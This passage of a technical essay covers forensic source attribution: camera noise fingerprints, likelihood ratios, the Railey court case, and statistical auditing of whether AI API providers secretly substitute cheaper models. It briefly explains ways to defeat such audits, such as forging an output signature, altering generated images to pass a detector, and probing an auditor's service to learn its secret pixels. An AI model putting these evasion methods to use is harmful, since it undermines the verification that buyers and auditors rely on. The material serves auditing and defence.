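Anyone who can check the signature can also forge it, because both require knowing the ellipse. A company that hosts an open model could therefore adjust a cheaper model's outputs to fit the ellipse. The signature is more useful for a secret model whose developer shares the ellipse with a trusted third party. If a user claims that the model produced a harmful answer and the developer denies it, the third party can check the answer's log-probabilities against the ellipse. A dishonest user might still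 piece together log-probabilities from several genuine answers, so the third party would also have to check that each step follows from the previous ones.

The signature can't show that one model derives from another, because changing the weights can change the ellipse.

### Secret pixels in generated images

An auditor can check image generators in a similar way if part of the test stays secret. *AuthPrint* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) considers a provider that passes an official audit and then switches to a cheaper model. While the provider still serves the genuine model, the auditor generates many pictures and chooses some pixel positions at random. As in *SPRINT*, the auditor then trains a network to predict the chosen pixels and expects larger errors on another generator's pictures.

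Yao and Juarez set the threshold to accept 95% of genuine pictures, so the test falsely rejects 5% of them. With the best settings, it missed none of the substitutes for StyleGAN2, even though they differed from the original only in how they were trained. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, it missed fewer than 5% of pictures from earlier versions when every picture used the same detailed prompt. With varied prompts, it missed more than 80%, so a single picture from an ordinary user would be weak evidence of which version made it. The test also missed many pictures from a moderately quantized copy of StyleGAN2.

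The researchers then altered pictures from four StyleGAN2 substitutes to make them pass as genuine. They had full access to the genuine generator but not to the auditor's network or the secret positions. All the altered pictures passed two other detectors, but none passed AuthPrint. Yao and Juarez acknowledge that the attack would probably succeed if the provider learned either secret.

A provider might learn the positions by submitting many altered pictures to the auditor's checking service and seeing which ones pass. Yao and Juarez estimate that finding 32 positions would take on the order of 100,000 queries. This is an upper limit, so a clever attacker might need fewer. They also estimate that working out the order of the positions would take about $10^{35}$ attempts. Keeping the order secret gives less protection than this number suggests, because the test averages the errors over all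 positions and the average doesn't depend on their order. The auditor would therefore have to limit how many pictures each user can check.

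## Stating how strong a match is

A match from the same test can be strong evidence in one case and weak in another. Its strength depends on both the test's false-alarm rate and how often the test detects true matches. The probability that the accusation is true also depends on how plausible it was before the test.

### From a false-alarm rate to a probability

Suppose a photograph matches a suspect's camera, and the test falsely matches one innocent camera in 42,000. The chance that the suspect's camera took the photograph also depends on how many other cameras could have taken it and on the other evidence. If a million cameras could have taken it and nothing else points to the suspect's, testing them all would produce about 24 false matches along with the true one, so the chance that the suspect's camera took it is only about 4%. Treating the false match rate of one in 42,000 as the chance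 that the suspect's camera is innocent is a mistake that statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy.

Bayes' rule gives the correct calculation:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_0 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_0)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)}$$

Here $H_1$ is the accusation, $H_0$ is the null hypothesis, $E$ is the test result, and the vertical bar means "given". The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds of the accusation before the test. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the accusation is true than if it is false. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds.

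With the 2009 error rates, a camera match has a likelihood ratio of $0.9762/0.000024$, or about 41,000. In the example with a million cameras, the prior odds are about one in a million, so the posterior odds are about 0.04. If only two cameras could have taken the photograph and both were equally likely, the prior odds would be 1, and a match would raise the probability that the matched camera took it to 99.998%. A camera fails to match 2.38% of its own photographs and almost all photographs from other cameras, so a failure to match divides the odds that it took the photograph by about 42.

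The examiner can estimate the likelihood ratio, but the prior odds depend on the rest of the case, which the judge or jury weighs. *Implementation of the Likelihood Ratio Framework for Camera Identification* (Van Houten, Alberink and Geradts, 2012) therefore says that experts should not comment on the probability of a common source. It also describes verbal scales, with phrases such as "strong support", as partly subjective, because the choice of phrase is likely to depend on the examiner's experience.

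### The Railey case

*Considerations on the Benchmarking of Media Forensics* (Kraetzer and Dittmann, 2015) reports that *United States v. Railey* was the first case in which a court accepted PRNU after a *Daubert* hearing. The FBI's expert used FIND Camera, a program developed from the Binghamton group's research with funding from the FBI and the Air Force Research Laboratory. He testified that the government had tested it on a million Flickr pictures and found a false-positive rate of less than one in a million. He had also run a small test with another Kodak camera identical to the suspect's. A second examiner found the suspect camera's serial number in all the questioned pictures.

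The quoted error rate is hard to reconcile with the published study, which found an overall false-alarm rate of about one in 42,000 and a same-model rate of about one in 2,200. If the innocent explanation is that another Kodak of the same model took the pictures, the published rates give a likelihood ratio of about 2,100. FIND Camera may have worked better than the published method, but even a million independent comparisons without a false alarm would show only that the rate was below about three in a million. Testing a second Kodak adds little evidence, because a test on one camera can't rule out a same-model rate as high as 95%.

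The serial number may have been the better evidence that this particular Kodak took the pictures. But serial numbers are easy to edit, and someone who planted the camera's noise pattern could have copied its serial number too. Together, the two findings are therefore stronger evidence against coincidence than against forgery.

Kraetzer and Dittmann did not have the court files, so they could not say exactly what the judge found. They found no public documents on the FBI's procedures for using the program, although courts applying *Daubert* consider standards and controls. They also recommend reviewing the method's general acceptance regularly, because researchers keep finding new attacks. A judge's 2011 decision to admit the evidence doesn't show that the method works on a phone sold in 2026.

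### Choosing the innocent explanation

The likelihood ratio for a match with the same camera can vary widely, depending on what else might have produced the picture. The ratios below use error rates from several studies. Where a study gave no suitable detection rate, the calculation uses an assumed one.

| Innocent explanation | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
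| A random camera from the 2009 Flickr test | 97.62% | 0.0024% | 41,000 |
| Another camera of the same model, 2009 | 97.62% | 0.046% | 2,100 |
| Another camera of the same model, median for recent models | 97.62% (assumed) | 0.3% | 325 |
| Another phone, underexposed picture | 85.7% | 0.54% | 160 |
| Another Fujifilm X-T30 | 100% (assumed) | 99.2% | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5, uncropped picture | 100% (assumed) | 100% | 1 |

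A ratio of 1 means the match does not favor either explanation. An examiner who quotes 41,000 when the realistic alternative is another X-T30 therefore badly misleads the court.

Martin and colleagues reported the rate for underexposed pictures and measured a false-alarm rate of 0.08% for normally exposed ones. They point out that Flickr users tend to post their best pictures, so the 2009 test included very few badly exposed ones. The 2009 pictures are also no longer available, so a defence expert cannot check the original results.

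In their 2025 review, Klier and Baier calculated the median of 0.3% from the rates that Iuliani and colleagues reported for recent camera models. Klier and Baier conclude that PRNU is still the standard for checking a single camera, provided nobody is trying to deceive the examiner, but that it "no longer constitutes a gold standard". They don't consider a match with a modern camera compelling evidence without further examination. Only ten of the 100 papers they reviewed reported both error rates needed to judge such a check, and the most recent of those ten to cover photographs was from 2016.

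The study's more reassuring figures also need caution. It lists 24 recent models with false-alarm rates below one in 100,000, but it included only about a thousand comparisons per model. Those models must have had no false matches, which by the rule of three shows only that their rates are below about 0.3%.

Published rates can't replace a check in the individual case. In *Identification of Cameras With Photo Response Non-Uniformity (PRNU) in Large Databases* (2010), Geradts and Van Houten of the Netherlands Forensic Institute advise examiners to take evenly lit pictures with at least ten cameras of the same make and model in each case, to test whether the patterns are really random. They had found that compression in cheap webcams and phones could make unrelated cameras look alike.

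If there are no false matches in a test of ten cameras, the false-alarm rate could still be 26%, and a match would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 4. To support a higher ratio, the examiner needs a larger study of cameras that process pictures in the same way.

### Ratios for an exact score

Dividing the detection rate by the false-alarm rate gives every match the same likelihood ratio, whether its PCE is 61 or 10,000. Researchers have tried to make the ratio depend on the PCE by fitting one curve to the scores of true matches and another to the scores of non-matching pairs, then dividing the height of the first curve at the observed score by the height of the second.

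This works badly when the two groups of scores are far apart. Suppose non-matching correlations average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and matching ones average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A questioned picture that scores 0.05 is 25 standard deviations above the non-matching average. If both groups follow bell curves, the likelihood ratio is about $10^{135}$. Changing the non-matching standard deviation to 0.0025 lowers the ratio to about $10^{86}$. Neither number means much, because both depend on the assumed shape of the non-matching curve far beyond any observed non-matching score.

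Van Houten and colleagues found this problem with a phone camera and a Sony camera. The ratios for true matches were implausibly high, and for some scores the ratio fell as the correlation rose, when it should have risen too. They expect the same trouble with human fingerprints, speech or any other evidence that separates sources very well. They propose recording only whether the score passes a threshold, which gives smaller but more reliable ratios.

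If the likelihood ratios are correct, no more than one innocent comparison in $k$ can have a ratio of $k$ or higher, because results that strong are at least $k$ times as probable when the accusation is true, and no probability can exceed 1. An expert who claims a ratio of a million for a score should therefore be able to show that innocent cameras get such scores no more than once in a million comparisons.

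Reinders, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Source‐anchored, trace‐anchored, and general match score‐based likelihood ratios*, tested this approach on 48 cameras, phones and tablets of 26 models. They compared three ways of choosing the non-matching pairs:

| Non-matching pairs | Innocent cameras with a ratio above 1 | Guilty cameras with a ratio of 1 or less |
|---|---|---|
| The questioned picture and other cameras | 2.67% | 0.52% |
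| The suspect's camera and other cameras' pictures | 4.09% | 0.83% |
| Other cameras and one another's pictures | 4.66% | 1.46% |

The choice mattered more for some cameras than others. For iPad Pro pictures, the share of misleading ratios against innocent cameras was 18.3% with the last method and 4.5% with the first. Comparing the questioned picture with other cameras worked best overall, probably because it accounts for anything unusual about that picture. Loison and colleagues use similar comparisons to calculate their background score.

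However, 61.5% of the ratios for true matches were infinite under the best method, because the fitted curve for non-matching scores had fallen to zero. Reinders and colleagues attribute this to the curve-fitting method. An infinite ratio would mean that no other camera could produce the score, and a test of 48 devices is too small to establish that. The tests also used small central crops of pictures made from raw files, so the error rates may not apply to ordinary JPEGs.

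A ratio based on a similarity score can also fail to reflect how rare the matching output is. Two language models that both answer 42 when asked for a random number agree perfectly, but this is weak evidence of a connection if many other models also answer 42. Agreement on an answer that no other model gives would be much stronger evidence, even though the similarity score could be the same.

### Many cameras and many endpoints

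Even with a likelihood ratio of 41,000, a large share of the matches from database searches can be false. If investigators compare a photograph with 6,827 cameras that didn't take it, they should expect $6{,}827 \times 0.000024$, or about 0.16, false matches. If the right camera is in the database in half of all such searches, each search produces an average of 0.49 true matches and 0.16 false ones, so about a quarter of all matches are false. If the right camera is there in only a tenth of searches, nearly two-thirds are false.

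Klier and Baier separate searching for a camera from verifying one. In a search, they consider missing the right camera worse than flagging a wrong one, because investigators can check the candidates later. They treat a match from a search as a lead that can't support a conviction by itself. To verify the match, the examiner should use new reference pictures, and other questioned pictures from the same source if there are any, because whatever caused a false match between the original picture and fingerprint will cause it again if the same comparison is repeated.

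The same calculation applies to API audits, except that a flag is evidence of substitution. After four turns, LINEUP detected 81% of substitutions and flagged 5.6% of honest sessions, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 14. If the buyer initially thinks there is a 10% chance of substitution, the prior odds are one to nine, and a flag raises the probability to about 62%. A pass lowers it to about 2%.

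The probability that a flagged endpoint has substituted its model depends heavily on the prior. In the audit of three unofficial resellers, LLMmap matched 11 of 24 endpoints to a model other than the one advertised. If we assume those results are correct and use that share as the prior for a similar reseller, a LINEUP flag raises the probability of substitution to about 92%.

The measured false-flag rate is also uncertain. It comes from nine false flags in 160 honest sessions, which gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 10% if the sessions are independent. With a prior of 10%, the probability of a substitution after a flag could therefore be from about 47% to 75%. It could be lower still for a substitute that is harder to detect than the average one in the tests.

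An auditor who tests a thousand honest endpoints once each should expect about 56 false flags, and publishing them would accuse honest providers. Retesting the flagged endpoints would leave about three, provided the false flags were due to chance. Two independent flags have a combined likelihood ratio of about 209, which raises a 10% prior to 96%.

An honest provider with an unusual system prompt may fail every time, so multiplying the ratios could make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The auditor should check for differences in settings before counting a second flag as new evidence.

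### Too few independent models

The strength of a claim that one model was copied from another is limited by how many independent models the test has been tried on, a limit that camera examiners mostly avoid. If a tester compares a suspected copy with 165 independently trained models and gets no false matches, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.8%, by the rule of three. At that rate, even a test that never misses a true copy would support a likelihood ratio of only about 55.

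The tester could compare every pair of the 165 models, making $165 \times 164/2 = 13{,}530$ comparisons. If these were independent, finding no false matches would put the upper limit on the false-match rate at about 0.022%. But each model appears in 164 of the pairs, so the comparisons overlap, as the Flickr ones did. Using each model only once leaves 82 independent pairs and an upper limit of about 3.6%.

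Fogliato and colleagues' formula puts the value of all the pairs between these extremes. The 13,530 comparisons are equivalent to about 3,200 independent ones if the covariance between pairs that share a model is 1% of the variance for a single pair, and to about 400 if it is 10%. A test with no false matches can't show which figure is closer. Reinders and colleagues face the same difficulty with their camera scores and say that no one yet knows how to correct the fitted curves for it.

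Real collections of models are probably less varied than their size suggests, because many commercial models come from a few developers and some derive from the same weights.

To show a false-alarm rate as low as the overall Flickr rate, a tester would need to test about 125,000 independent models without a false match. Camera factories can supply that many sensors, but nobody will train that many large language models for a test. Tests that compare only models' answers usually can't avoid this limit. Tests that rely on a random choice made during training, such as the order of the hidden units, can avoid it because their false-alarm rates come mainly from that randomness.

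### What a report should contain

Geradts and Van Houten say that forensic examiners should consider the method's error rates in their reports and state their conclusions in Bayesian terms. Using the Flickr error rates, an examiner could write, "This result is about 2,100 times more probable if the suspect's camera took the picture than if another camera of the same model did." This wording includes both explanations and leaves the prior odds to the court.

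The reader also needs enough detail to check whether the error rates fit the case. The examples below describe an invented camera case and an invented audit using LINEUP.

| Item | Camera report | API audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did this phone take this picture? | Did this endpoint serve the advertised model in this session? |
| Null hypothesis | Another phone of the same model took it | It served that model with the official settings |
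| Comparison sources | Ten other phones of the same model | Four answers per turn from the official API |
| Software and date | The software version on every phone, including the one in the picture's metadata, and the test date | The model version, settings and time of every request |
| Number of comparisons | Ten phones, one picture, two orientations | One endpoint, one session, four turns |
| False-alarm rate | 0 of 10 phones, upper limit 26% | 9 of 160 earlier sessions, interval 3% to 10% |
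| Detection rate | 38 of 40 known pictures, interval 83% to 99% | 81% of 240 earlier sessions, interval 76% to 85% |
| Not tested | Portrait mode, image generators, forged fingerprints | Other substitutes, occasional substitution, changes to the official API |

The reported number of comparisons should include the ones that found nothing. If an auditor tested 40 endpoints and reports only the two that failed, readers can't tell that about two would have failed even if all 40 had served the advertised model. A camera examiner who searched a database should likewise give its size.

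The intervals should reflect the number of independent sources, such as the ten phones, even if the examiner takes many pictures with each. If the examiner uses a published study to support a lower false-alarm rate, the report should name the study and explain how its cameras, software and pictures resemble those in the case.
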